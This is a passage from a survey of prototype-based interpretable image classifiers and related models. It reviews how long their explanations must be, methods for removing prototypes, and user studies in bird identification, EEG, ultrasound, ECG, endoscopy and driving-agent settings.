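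Soria and colleagues also build explanations from distances between individual patches and prototypes. If a patch is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from B. One listed distance therefore limits many others, but these explanations are still long in practice. The researchers trained one ProtoPNet for each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and counted how many of the highest similarities they had to list before the prediction was certain. The table gives the averages for six of the datasets.

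| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | List for correct predictions | List for wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations that list the ten best matches are misleading. The averages don't quite show this, because an average of 12.3 for cars could include many photographs that need fewer than ten matches. The conclusion is much safer for birds and flowers. Wrong predictions needed longer lists, so users could treat a long list as a sign that the network is uncertain. For wrong predictions on CUB, the method based on distances explained nothing, because it had to list all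 98,000 pairs of patches and prototypes.

A guarantee is a strict requirement. It must hold even if all the unlisted prototypes take their least favourable values at once. Perhaps no photograph would produce that combination, so a shorter list might be enough for every real bird. The long lists therefore show that a few matches prove little, but not that 200 prototypes mattered equally to the result.

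In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to four more designs. The table gives their results on CUB for lists of the highest similarities, with the standard deviation after each average.

| Design | Accuracy | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 |

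The Gaussian version replaces each point-like prototype with a distribution that has its own width. It needed less than a third as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, with slightly lower accuracy. PIP-Net needed the fewest, partly because of its design. Its weights are never negative and mostly zero, so the few prototypes connected to the predicted class determine that class's score exactly. No presence score can exceed 1, which limits the scores of the other classes.

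A patient person could inspect 18 prototypes, but the standard deviation of 38 means that some photographs needed many more. PIP-Net also needed more on Oxford Flowers, where its shortest lists averaged 103. The number can differ between networks of the same design, as the two ProtoPNets trained on CUB needed averages of 239 and 314 prototypes across correct and wrong predictions. Removing redundant prototypes after training would shorten the lists, but Soria and colleagues did not do this. On CUB, the distance-based methods exceeded the time limit for TesNet and the Gaussian version, and one of them took about 41 minutes per photograph for ProtoPNet.

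### Removing a prototype

If a prototype contributes to the output, removing it should have a predictable effect. Tamkin and colleagues did a similar test with codebooks and found that swapping codes changed a network's predictions. In a prototype network, the immediate effect is easy to calculate, because setting a prototype's last-layer weights to zero removes exactly its share of each class score. Removing a bad prototype without damaging the network is harder.

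Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, approach this through the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that perform about equally well on a task. Finding every such network is infeasible, so they fix the backbone and the prototypes and look only for good last-layer weights. Each prototype connects only to its own class. Near the best weights $w^*$, the loss is roughly

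$$\ell(w)\approx \ell(w^*)+\tfrac12 (w-w^*)^T H (w-w^*),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how fast the loss rises in each direction. The weights that keep the loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid around $w^*$. To remove a prototype, their method, Proto-RSet, keeps only the part of the ellipsoid in which that prototype's weight is zero. If no such part exists, the method reports that the prototype cannot be removed within the limit.

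Suppose two similar prototypes both have a best weight of 1, and $H$ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to zero while leaving the second at 1 raises the loss by 0.5. Also raising the second weight to 1.9 reduces that increase to 0.095. If the limit allows an increase of 0.1, the first prototype can be removed only if the second weight is raised to compensate. In one real case, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

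Donnelly and colleagues tested this by adding a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and leaving the other 100 species unchanged. From several trained ProtoPNets, they chose one that did much worse on photographs without squares, which suggested that it relied on them. They judged that 27 of its 1,509 prototypes clearly focused on the squares. For each of the 27, the box marking the prototype lay entirely on a square, as did the three most similar training patches.

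The participants, recruited online, had to find and remove such prototypes. Of the 51 who finished, the researchers rejected 20, who had either found at most two of the 27 prototypes on the researchers' list or removed more than two from photographs without squares. The other 31 removed 80.8 prototypes on average, three times the number on the list. Some of the extra removals were mistakes, but the list also left out prototypes whose boxes lay only partly on a square. The task took 33.6 minutes on average.

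The researchers then applied four removal methods to each participant's choices and measured the change in accuracy on photographs without squares.

| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | -6.4 ± 2.9 | almost none |
| Set the weights to zero and retrain the last layer | -0.6 ± 0.6 | 8.4 minutes |
| Retrain the network with a penalty (ProtoPDebug) | +0.8 ± 10.4 | 93.7 minutes |
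| Proto-RSet | -0.5 ± 0.7 | 2.1 minutes |

Proto-RSet preserved accuracy as well as retraining the last layer did. It also guarantees that the removed prototypes keep a weight of zero, which retraining does not. ProtoPDebug sometimes improved the network and sometimes damaged it badly.

These results show that people can edit a prototype network quickly without harming it, but they don't show that the edited network has stopped relying on the squares. The accuracy test used photographs without squares, so a prototype that matched squares had little to match. A more direct test would add one species' square to a photograph of another species and check whether the prediction changes, both before and after the removal. The backbone is also unchanged. Its receptive field is wide, so a vector under a bird's head might still carry information about a nearby square. Participants and researchers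 chose prototypes by their boxes, so they would have missed a prototype whose box lay on the head but whose match depended on the square.

Donnelly and colleagues also removed up to 100 prototypes at random from networks, using six different backbones and three datasets. Each time, Proto-RSet kept accuracy about the same or raised it slightly. This makes editing safe, but it also means many prototypes are replaceable. Two networks with the same backbone and equal accuracy can have different prototypes behind the same prediction. Each explanation may be right about its own network, but neither shows that the named feature is necessary for recognising the bird.

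Some prototypes are hard to replace. In a network that sorted images of skin lesions into seven categories, Donnelly and colleagues marked 10 of the 21 prototypes for removal because they fell outside the lesion or duplicated others. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The method identified the tenth, which looked just as irrelevant, as one that could not be removed, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The network may have used something next to the lesion, or the box marking the prototype may have been in the wrong place. The drop in accuracy shows that the prototype mattered, but not which explanation is correct.

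## Whether people understand a model better when shown its prototypes

People may learn nothing from a prototype explanation even when its box marks the right pixels and the matches it shows decided the output. Researchers test this with user studies, but the studies measure different things. Some researchers ask people which explanation they prefer, while others test whether people can recognise what a prototype stands for, predict the model's answer, or notice when that answer is wrong.

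The claim for prototype layers is that seeing a model's prototypes helps people understand it better or make better decisions. The most direct tests are whether people can predict the model's answers, which measures understanding, and whether they notice its errors, which measures the quality of their decisions. Recognising a prototype helps with both but is not enough, because a recognisable prototype may have little effect on the output. Preferences, such as the ratings that Jia and colleagues collected for AMP, are the weakest evidence, since people can prefer an explanation without learning anything from it.

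### HIVE's two tasks

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first user studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each of the 19 studies covered one method and had 50 participants. They also tested Grad-CAM heat maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 and heat maps from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. They tested all four methods on CUB and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds.

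In the agreement task, participants saw ten photographs, each with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The model was wrong about half of the photographs.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 59.8% |
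| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 51.6% |

The last column is the average of the two halves, and guessing would give 50%. ProtoPNet is slightly ahead, but its users still believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

The experiment cannot show how much of this trust came from the explanations. It had no group that saw predictions without explanations, because with the names hidden such a group would have had no basis for judging them. People may also tend to say yes. ProtoPNet's users accepted 63% of all the predictions they saw, so the gap of about 20 percentage points between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions is more informative. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but not reliably.

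The distinction task removes the bias towards answering yes. Participants saw four explanations for the same photograph, one for each of the model's four most likely species, and picked the one they thought was correct. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, they chose the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, compared with 25% for guessing. With ProtoTree, participants made the last two decisions in the tree by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. These decisions also led to one of four species, and participants reached the right one 33.8% of the time.

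ProtoPNet's explanations were so long that Kim and colleagues showed each person only four photographs, all of which the network had classified correctly. The distinction task therefore provides no evidence on whether ProtoPNet's prototypes help people find the right bird when the network is wrong, which is when they most need help. Even with only four photographs, the ProtoPNet studies took people 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the Grad-CAM studies.

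### Do people and networks see the same likeness?

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to its matching region, from 1 to 4. For ProtoTree, people's ratings had practically no correlation with the network's scores (0.06).

Kim and colleagues' ratings do not establish how large the gap is between ProtoPNet's judgements and people's. They report rank correlations of -0.25 in one task and -0.52 in the other, where a negative number means agreement, presumably because they gave the closest match rank 1. Neither result is statistically significant, and they conclude that there is a gap. But the reported p-values (0.49 and 0.12) fit a calculation on only ten points, presumably one for each rank, and with so few points even a correlation of -0.52 can easily miss significance. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments with noise and compression do show that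 a gap exists.

Participants seemed to understand the rule but could not apply it as the networks did. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, ProtoPNet's users gave an average rating of 2.9 to the prototypes of species they judged correct and about 2.0 to those of species they judged incorrect. They were choosing the bird whose prototypes looked most like the photograph, as the network is supposed to do. ProtoTree's users answered 86.5% of questions correctly on a simple practice tree about fruit, so unfamiliarity with decision trees does not explain their poor results.

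They also overestimated how well they understood. ProtoPNet's users rated their own understanding at 4.1, where 4 means good, before the distinction task, and at 3.7 after they learned their scores. Many people still valued explanations, even ones that helped them little. Across all 19 studies, people said they would give up explanations only for a model that was more accurate, by 6.2 points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds and by 10.9 points for a high-risk one such as driving.

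### Davoodi's objections and experiments

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticize HIVE for covering only two prototype networks and one dataset. They also object to its use of graded ratings, which are unreliable when people understand the grades differently, and of ProtoPNet's imprecise rectangular boxes. Finally, they object that HIVE sorted the prototypes by species and hid their similarity scores, although the network uses the scores of all its prototypes together.

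The last objection matters most, because a person who can't see the scores lacks information that the network's last layer uses. The objection about ratings is also fair, since noisy ratings lower any correlation. Davoodi and colleagues add that participants could not be expected to know the fine differences between 200 species. This objection is weaker for ProtoPNet's distinction task, because the correct species was always the one the network had predicted. A participant could succeed by working out the network's answer, without knowing anything about birds.

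Davoodi and colleagues trained six prototype networks, each with a ResNet-18 backbone, on birds, cars and seven groups of animals such as foxes, wolves and domestic cats. Two of the networks, Deformable ProtoPNet and SPARROW, are variants of ProtoPNet. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position, and SPARROW adds loss terms that make prototypes narrower and more distinct. They also included ACE, a post-hoc method that cuts photographs into segments and clusters the segments by their representations in an ordinary classifier.

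In the first experiment, people saw two prototypes from different methods and said which was good, or chose "both" or "none". The second worked the same way, but people compared pairs, each with a prototype and the region it matched, and said which pairs showed similar things. In the third, people guessed which class the network had predicted.

| Method | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar | Predictions guessed correctly |
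|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not applicable |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The contrast between the first two columns is the most useful result. People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes as good parts, but judged fewer than half of its matches to be similar. The first column is a fairly easy test, because the instructions defined a good patch as one that shows only identifying parts of the subject. A prototype that shows only a bird's head meets this definition regardless of what the network responds to there.

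Davoodi and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the low figures in the second column. A classifier is correct whenever an image is closer to the right prototype than to the others. If a photograph of a fox is at distance 5 from the fox prototype and at distance 6 from all the rest, the network classifies it correctly, even though nothing in the photograph looks much like the prototype. They saw this with a TesNet that had only seven prototypes, one for each group of animals. It was about 88% accurate, but its prototypes looked very little like the images they were matched with.

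People could get the high scores in the third column without looking at the pictures, so the scores are not strong evidence of understanding. Participants saw the network's ten strongest prototypes in order, each with a relative confidence and a number that stood for its class. If seven of the ten belong to class 17 and the other three, with lower confidences, belong to class 42, the answer is 17 whatever the pictures show. The task tests whether people can follow the last step of the calculation. They can when each prototype belongs to one class, but they have much more trouble with ProtoPool, which showed three class numbers for each prototype.

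The researchers also used only images for which the ten strongest prototypes alone gave the same prediction as the full network, so even ProtoPool's 48.8% comes from its easier cases. Just 12% of its decisions on CUB met that condition, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the share only to 39%.

### Recognising what a prototype shows

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann et al., 2022) tested whether people could recognize a class from its prototypes. In a game of "Guess who?", 15 people saw prototypes for ten everyday ImageNet classes, such as snowmobiles, and guessed which class the prototypes belonged to. They guessed correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% of the time with ProtoTree's.

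This result is weak evidence about the network. ProtoPNet takes each prototype from a training photograph of its own class, and some of the snowmobile prototypes show the whole vehicle. A few random patches from snowmobile photographs might do nearly as well, but the study had no such control. ProtoTree was at a disadvantage because its classes share prototypes. The first prototypes on the path to "snowmobile" help separate large groups of classes and need not resemble a snowmobile.

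When the same people judged the prototypes one by one, they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class. People can therefore identify a class from a set of ten prototypes even if most of them contribute little, so success with a whole set does not prove that each prototype means something.

In a stricter test, *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) asked 120 people which of four regions in an image they had not seen before corresponded to a given prototype. DisParQ selects 16 prototypes for each photograph from a bank of 1,024, assigns every patch to exactly one of them, and records how each part looks, such as the type of a wheel, in a separate code. Its prototypes come from a frozen vision foundation model without class labels, and training requires a small decoder to reproduce that model's summary of the whole photograph from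 the parts and codes alone.

People chose the right region 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 53% for CFM, a method that names its concepts with words from a fixed vocabulary. Random guessing would give 25%. If we assume that people either recognise the part or guess at random, they recognised it in about 59%, 47% and 37% of cases respectively. They also rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than those of the other two methods.

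This is the most convincing of the recognition results here, because people had to apply what they had learned about a prototype to a new image. Like Michalski and colleagues' study of split prototypes, however, it tests whether each prototype stands for one thing, not whether people can predict what the model will do. Removing DisParQ's appearance codes lowers the accuracy of a simple classifier by 12.2 points, so someone who recognises every part still lacks information that the classifier uses. The decoder also combines all the parts through a small transformer, so the explanation does not give scores that a person can add up. Pardyl and colleagues measure how much a part matters by removing it and recording how far the predicted class's score falls.

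### Predicting the model and spotting its errors

Borycki and colleagues ran two user studies of EPIC, which rotates the channels of a trained network to make them easier to interpret. Each study had 60 participants per dataset. One study repeated HIVE's agreement task. On CUB, participants believed 61.1% of the correct predictions and 70.6% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions had been correct, participants would have judged only 45% of them correctly. On ImageNet, they did slightly better than chance, believing 63.7% of the correct predictions and 55.3% of the wrong ones.

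Borycki and colleagues claim that EPIC is easier to interpret than heat maps, but this first user study does not support that. In their table, Grad-CAM scores higher than EPIC on both correct and wrong predictions in both datasets. The Grad-CAM figures match those in HIVE, so they were apparently reused from there. The two methods were therefore probably not tested on the same people, which makes the comparison rough.

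The other study repeats Ma and colleagues' prediction test, in which people see explanations for the two most likely classes and say which one the network chose. Borycki and colleagues list their results beside earlier ones on CUB.

| Explanations from | Predictions identified |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 51.5% |
| EPIC | 55.0% |
| PIP-Net | 60.0% |
| Ma and colleagues' network | 62.1% |
| InfoDisent | 64.7% |
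| LucidPPN | 67.9% |

All six are prototype methods, and guessing gives 50%. EPIC's improvement over guessing is statistically significant, but it amounts to about one more correct answer in 20. With the best method, the improvement was less than four in 20. Most of the figures come from separate studies, so small differences in rank mean little.

ProtoPNet's 51.5% is hard to reconcile with the 96.0% that Davoodi and colleagues found, since both studies asked people which class the network had predicted. The main difference is that Davoodi's participants had class numbers and confidences to add up, while people in the two-class studies had to compare the explanations for two rival classes, often similar birds. People can easily follow ProtoPNet's calculation when they are given the numbers, but they have little idea what those numbers are from the pictures alone.

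Prototypes can also be generated instead of cropped from photographs. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) does this for a classifier that has already been trained, so it can provide explanations even when the training data are private. It trains an image generator to draw pictures that activate one channel strongly and the others as little as possible. Borycki and colleagues argue that these pictures have clearer meanings than cropped patches, which often contain irrelevant background.

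However, each picture starts from the name of a class, and training penalises it for moving too far from that starting point. The generator is therefore likely to produce something people can name, even if the channel responds to only a small detail in the picture. Participants might do very well on a recognition task with such pictures and still be unable to predict the classifier's output.

### Comparisons with heat maps and ordinary examples

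Prototypes should help people more than explanations of an ordinary network do, as well as beating chance and other prototype networks. HIVE provides two relevant comparisons.

In the distinction task, people identified the correct species 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 54.5% with ProtoPNet, but the two groups had different information. Kim and colleagues scaled the four Grad-CAM heat maps together, so a class with a stronger signal had a brighter map. They removed the similarity scores, weights and heat maps from ProtoPNet's explanations and shuffled the prototypes, because they wanted to see what people themselves found similar. Grad-CAM's users could therefore often find the class the model scored highest by looking for the brightest map, a cue that ProtoPNet's users didn't have.

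The results on wrong predictions suggest that Grad-CAM heat maps helped people identify the network's answer but not correct it. When the ordinary network was wrong, people using the heat maps picked the right species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing, but could identify the network's answer 53.6% of the time.

The second comparison is closer to "this looks like that". Kim and colleagues repeated the agreement task for Grad-CAM and BagNet but added three example photographs of the predicted species, because ProtoPNet's explanations already include the photographs its prototypes come from.

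| Explanation | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM alone | 52.6% |
| Grad-CAM with three examples | 60.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 59.8% |
| BagNet alone | 59.0% |
| BagNet with three examples | 64.0% |

With three examples added, an ordinary network with a heat map did as well as ProtoPNet. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 16 to 36 points on each half of the task, so BagNet's four-point lead may be due to chance. Still, the results show no sign that ProtoPNet's learned prototypes helped people more than a few ordinary photographs of the species. The examples mostly made people more willing to believe correct predictions, and users of Grad-CAM with examples still believed 63.2% of the wrong ones.

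Kim and colleagues describe these photographs only as examples of the predicted class. Searching for the training images closest to the new photograph in latent space might give people more useful examples, or it might find misleading ones for the same reason the network made its mistake. Liu and Arık's comparison of clusters with nearest neighbours does not show which would happen, because their participants judged similarity rather than predicting the model's answer.

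Davoodi and colleagues' results for ACE are more favourable to built-in prototypes. When people chose between a patch from ACE's clusters and a prototype, they preferred ProtoTree's prototypes 79% of the time, TesNet's 76%, ProtoPNet's 66% and ProtoPool's 57%. They preferred those of SPARROW and Deformable ProtoPNet only 48% of the time. Four of the six designs thus produced more recognisable parts than clustering an ordinary network's representations afterwards. ACE also scored lowest for similarity, though for ACE people saw two patches from the same cluster, while for the prototype networks they saw the most important matches for a given image. ACE makes no predictions, so this comparison covers recognition only.

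A fair test of prediction would give ProtoPNet and an ordinary classifier the same backbone and present both in the same format. One group would see ten prototypes with their matching regions and scores, and the other would see the ten closest training patches from the ordinary network, also with scores. A third group could see random patches of the predicted species, which would show how much people learn just from seeing more photographs of the bird. Half of the models' predictions should be wrong. HIVE's participants were not bird experts, so the test should also include people who know the subject. An ornithologist or a doctor may learn more from a matching patch than a novice would.

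## What doctors, and users outside photography, gain from prototypes

Doctors act on a model's output, so prototypes are useful to them if they lead to better decisions. But medical tools often show prototypes alongside the model's prediction, and a correct prediction helps doctors even if they ignore the prototypes.

### Reading brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive care units use it to detect seizures and related patterns that can harm the brain. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents a prototype network that sorts 50-second recordings into six classes: seizures, four kinds of rhythmic or periodic activity, and everything else. Each of its 45 prototypes is a whole recording. Each class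 has five prototypes. Because many recordings fall between two classes, each of the 15 pairs of classes also has one.

The eight people who completed the study included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with the model's help. Their accuracy averaged 47% alone and 71% with help. Every participant did better with help, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

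The help was a matching prototype and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for the six classes. Nobody saw the chart without the prototype. A participant who ignored the prototype and always picked the tallest bar would have scored as well as the model, so the study can't show how much of the 24-point gain came from the prototypes. In the survey afterwards, one participant wrote that it was "useful to have the probabilities". Another thought the model was worst at finding comparable recordings.

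The three participants who had help in the first round averaged 49% when they worked alone in the second, and the five who started without help averaged 46% alone. The slight difference gives little sign that the prototypes taught people to read EEGs, though the groups are too small to settle the question. All seven people who answered the survey still felt that the round with help had made them better at identifying the patterns.

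An ordinary network could also have supplied matching cases. Barnett and colleagues looked up the ten nearest recordings to each test recording in latent space and counted how many had the same label. The share was 71% for the prototype network and 65% for the ordinary network they had built it from. Part of this gap may come from the prototype network's longer input, since the ordinary network was designed for 10-second recordings. A doctor still has to guess whether two recordings match because of their amplitude, the spacing of their peaks or something else.

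### Estimating the age of a pregnancy

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested the effect of a model's estimates separately from the effect of prototype explanations. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Each judged 65 images in three rounds at least a day apart. They saw only the image in the first round, the image and the model's estimate in the second, and a prototype explanation as well in the third.

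The model was a ProtoPNet that assigned each image to one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. It had 65 prototypes, too many to show, so the researchers removed the small weights and retrained the network. Four prototypes then accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%.

| Information | Average error in days | Estimates within the model's range |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 | 35% |
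| Image and model's estimate | 15.7 | 70% |
| Image, estimate and prototypes | 14.3 | 73% |
| Model without a person | 9.4 | |

The model's estimate reduced the average error by 7.8 days, a statistically significant change (p = 0.008). The prototypes reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which wasn't significant (p = 0.6). That test treats each round as if it had different participants. A paired test is more suitable, and applying it to each participant's published change gives a p-value of about 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.5-day improvement to a 1.7-day deterioration. The prototypes may have helped somewhat, but the study doesn't show that they did. Practice could also explain a small improvement, because the round with prototypes always came last.

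Individual results varied widely around the average. With prototypes, three participants improved their estimates by about six or seven days, while two got worse by more than four. One of those two wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. Another participant, whose error hardly changed, found that the heat maps and boxes often had nothing to do with the test image. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI didn't predict who benefited, but people who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose estimates had improved.

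Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far participants moved towards the model's estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{revised estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}.$$

If someone first estimates 200 days, the model predicts 220 and the person settles on 213, they have moved 13 of the 20 days towards the model's prediction, which is a weight of 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 without prototypes and 0.71 with them, not a significant difference.

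Following the model more often is only good when the model is right, so the researchers counted a decision as appropriate if the participant moved towards the model when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or did not move when it was further away. The share of appropriate decisions was 65.8% without prototypes and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. Prototypes didn't increase trust in the model either, though participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates.

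### Judging heartbeats

In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) asked whether prototypes for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, are better examples when a network learns them without diagnoses. ProtoSSL first learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled ECGs. It compares each recording with all the prototypes and is trained to give similar results for two recordings from the same patient.

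The method then assigns prototypes to diagnoses by scoring each pair. It takes the prototype's average similarity to ECGs with the diagnosis, subtracts its average similarity to ECGs without it, and divides by the typical spread. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.5 and the spread is 0.1, the prototype scores 3 for that diagnosis. A prototype with averages of 0.9 and 0.8 and the same spread scores only 1, because it is very similar to ECGs both with and without the diagnosis. An algorithm chooses 14 different prototypes for each diagnosis to maximize the total score. Projection then replaces each prototype with a one-second excerpt from a real ECG with its assigned diagnosis.

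Seven final-year medical students compared ProtoSSL with a network that had learned its prototypes from diagnoses in the usual way. For each of 20 cases, they judged whether the prototype was a good example of the predicted diagnosis and whether it was a convincing match for the patient's ECG. They didn't know which network had produced which prototype.

| Judgement | ProtoSSL | Prototypes learned from diagnoses |
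|---|---|---|
| Good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Convincing match | 82.9% | 67.9% |

Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.016), although the students agreed with one another only modestly. ProtoSSL was slightly less accurate on this dataset, with an average AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.900 for the other model. AUROC is the chance that an ECG with a given condition scores higher than one without it. Song and colleagues suggest that training on diagnoses favours patterns that separate the classes, even when these are not typical examples.

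That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it. ProtoSSL had learned from an additional database of ECGs, while the other network had learned only from the dataset used in the test. A third network, trained on the additional database with diagnoses, would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers didn't show its prototypes to the students. The two networks whose prototypes the students did see had diagnosed all 20 cases correctly, so the students never saw a convincing match that supported a wrong answer.

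Most of this research lacks a control with random prototypes, but a separate experiment in *ProtoSSL* comes close to one. It used an existing ECG network, unchanged, to detect structural heart disease. The AUROC was 0.785 with prototypes found by clustering and 0.788 with random vectors, each replaced by its nearest training example with the right label. Clustering therefore did not improve accuracy in that network. ProtoSSL, with a different network, reached 0.810. The students did not judge the random examples, but they might have rated some of them as good, since each came from a patient with the condition.

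### Turning gut tissue into rules

A doctor given a list of matching images still has to combine the evidence. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) turned prototypes into short written rules for endoscopy images of the gut. They clustered an already trained vision model's representations of patches of normal and abnormal tissue, and used the cluster centres as prototypes. To calculate a patch's similarity to a prototype, they divided its distance to that prototype by the sum of its distances to all the prototypes, then subtracted the result from 1. With two prototypes at distances of 1 and 3, the similarities are 0.75 and 0.25.

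The method rescales these numbers and describes each as low, medium or high. A rule might classify a patch as abnormal if its similarity to an abnormal prototype is high and its similarity to a normal one is low. The full image counts as abnormal if at least half of its 196 patches do. For one dataset, the method produced 35 rules with at most six conditions each, and Vasilakakis and Iakovidis report that the rules reproduce the classifier's decisions exactly. The method's AUROC on this dataset was 0.80, compared with 0.83 for two standard classifiers that used the same representations.

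Six conditions are few enough to read, but the rules are clear only if readers can tell what tissue they refer to. For the classification datasets, the researchers gave every patch the label of its whole image. Healthy tissue beside a lesion therefore counted as abnormal during clustering, and an "abnormal" prototype might show healthy tissue. The researchers acknowledge this risk and leave testing the rules with clinicians to future work.

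They also used the rules to find faults in artificial images. Real images of polyps, which are growths on the gut wall, had an average of 124 abnormal patches, while images from a generator called StyleGAN had 85. One prototype was the closest abnormal match for 10% of the patches in real polyps but for none in StyleGAN's. An engineer could look at that prototype to see what kind of tissue the generator had failed to produce. A single quality score would not show this, and the rules can be useful here even if they don't help with a diagnosis.

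### Example states for a driving agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In an ordinary agent, an encoder computes a representation of the current state, such as the view of a racetrack, and a final layer turns that representation into an action. The prototype wrapper, which Kenny and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the trained encoder but replaces the final layer with a comparison between the representation and example states for each action.

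*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) scores actions using ProtoPNet's similarity formula. An action's score is the sum of the current state's similarities to that action's prototypes, each multiplied by a weight that the designer sets by hand. Suppose "accelerate" and "turn left" each have one prototype with a weight of 1. If the current state is at a squared distance of 0.1 from the first and 1 from the second, accelerating scores 2.40 and turning left scores 0.69. The current state's similarity to the example states thus determines what the agent does, although the encoder still determines which states count as similar.

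In the original wrapper, people chose the example states. Vamshi and Yang automate the choice by training a small network to group states that lead to the same action while preserving the local structure of the data. They then use the real state closest to the centre of each group as the prototype for that action. The table shows the average reward in a car-racing game and in a task where a simulated robot walks on two legs.

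| Source of prototypes | Car racing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| No prototypes (original agent) | 219.6 | 312.3 |
| Vamshi and Yang's method | 220.9 | 312.1 |
| Original wrapper's examples | 220.7 | 308.3 |
| Learned together with the task | -10.2 | 197.9 |
| k-means centres for each action | -1.6 | -105.7 |

Wrapping the agent with well-chosen prototypes barely reduced its reward, but using k-means centres as the prototypes made it useless at both tasks. Vamshi and Yang argue that simple averages are sensitive to outliers and combine different situations that call for the same action.

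One study tested the explanations on two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototypes for the car-racing agent. The other group read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Everyone then saw 20 driving scenes and rated how likely the car was to drive safely. The car drove safely in ten ordinary scenes and failed in the other ten, which had unfamiliar roads and red obstacles.

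People who had seen the prototypes and people who hadn't gave similar ratings for the ordinary scenes. For the unfamiliar scenes, those who had seen the prototypes anticipated the failures better, while the others tended to overestimate safety. The prototypes didn't increase people's reported confidence.

Vamshi and Yang's description of the study gives no significance test, and the mention of millions of simulations may itself have made the other group more trusting. Because the agent failed in every unfamiliar scene and succeeded in every ordinary one, a participant could do well by noticing that a scene looked nothing like the prototypes, without understanding how the agent chose its actions. Users might find that warning valuable, but a few ordinary frames from the training track could also provide it. Showing a third group randomly chosen frames would test whether the selection of prototypes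 mattered.

Participants also rated the automatic prototypes about equal to human-chosen ones for acceleration, and slightly preferred the human-chosen ones for the other actions. Vamshi and Yang claim that their method offers the same benefit in tasks too complex for people to pick prototypes, such as controlling a simulated humanoid whose state is a long list of physical measurements. The method preserves the agent's reward there. But if people can't pick an example state because they can't interpret the numbers, they will probably struggle to understand one that an algorithm has picked.

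### Sentences and sounds

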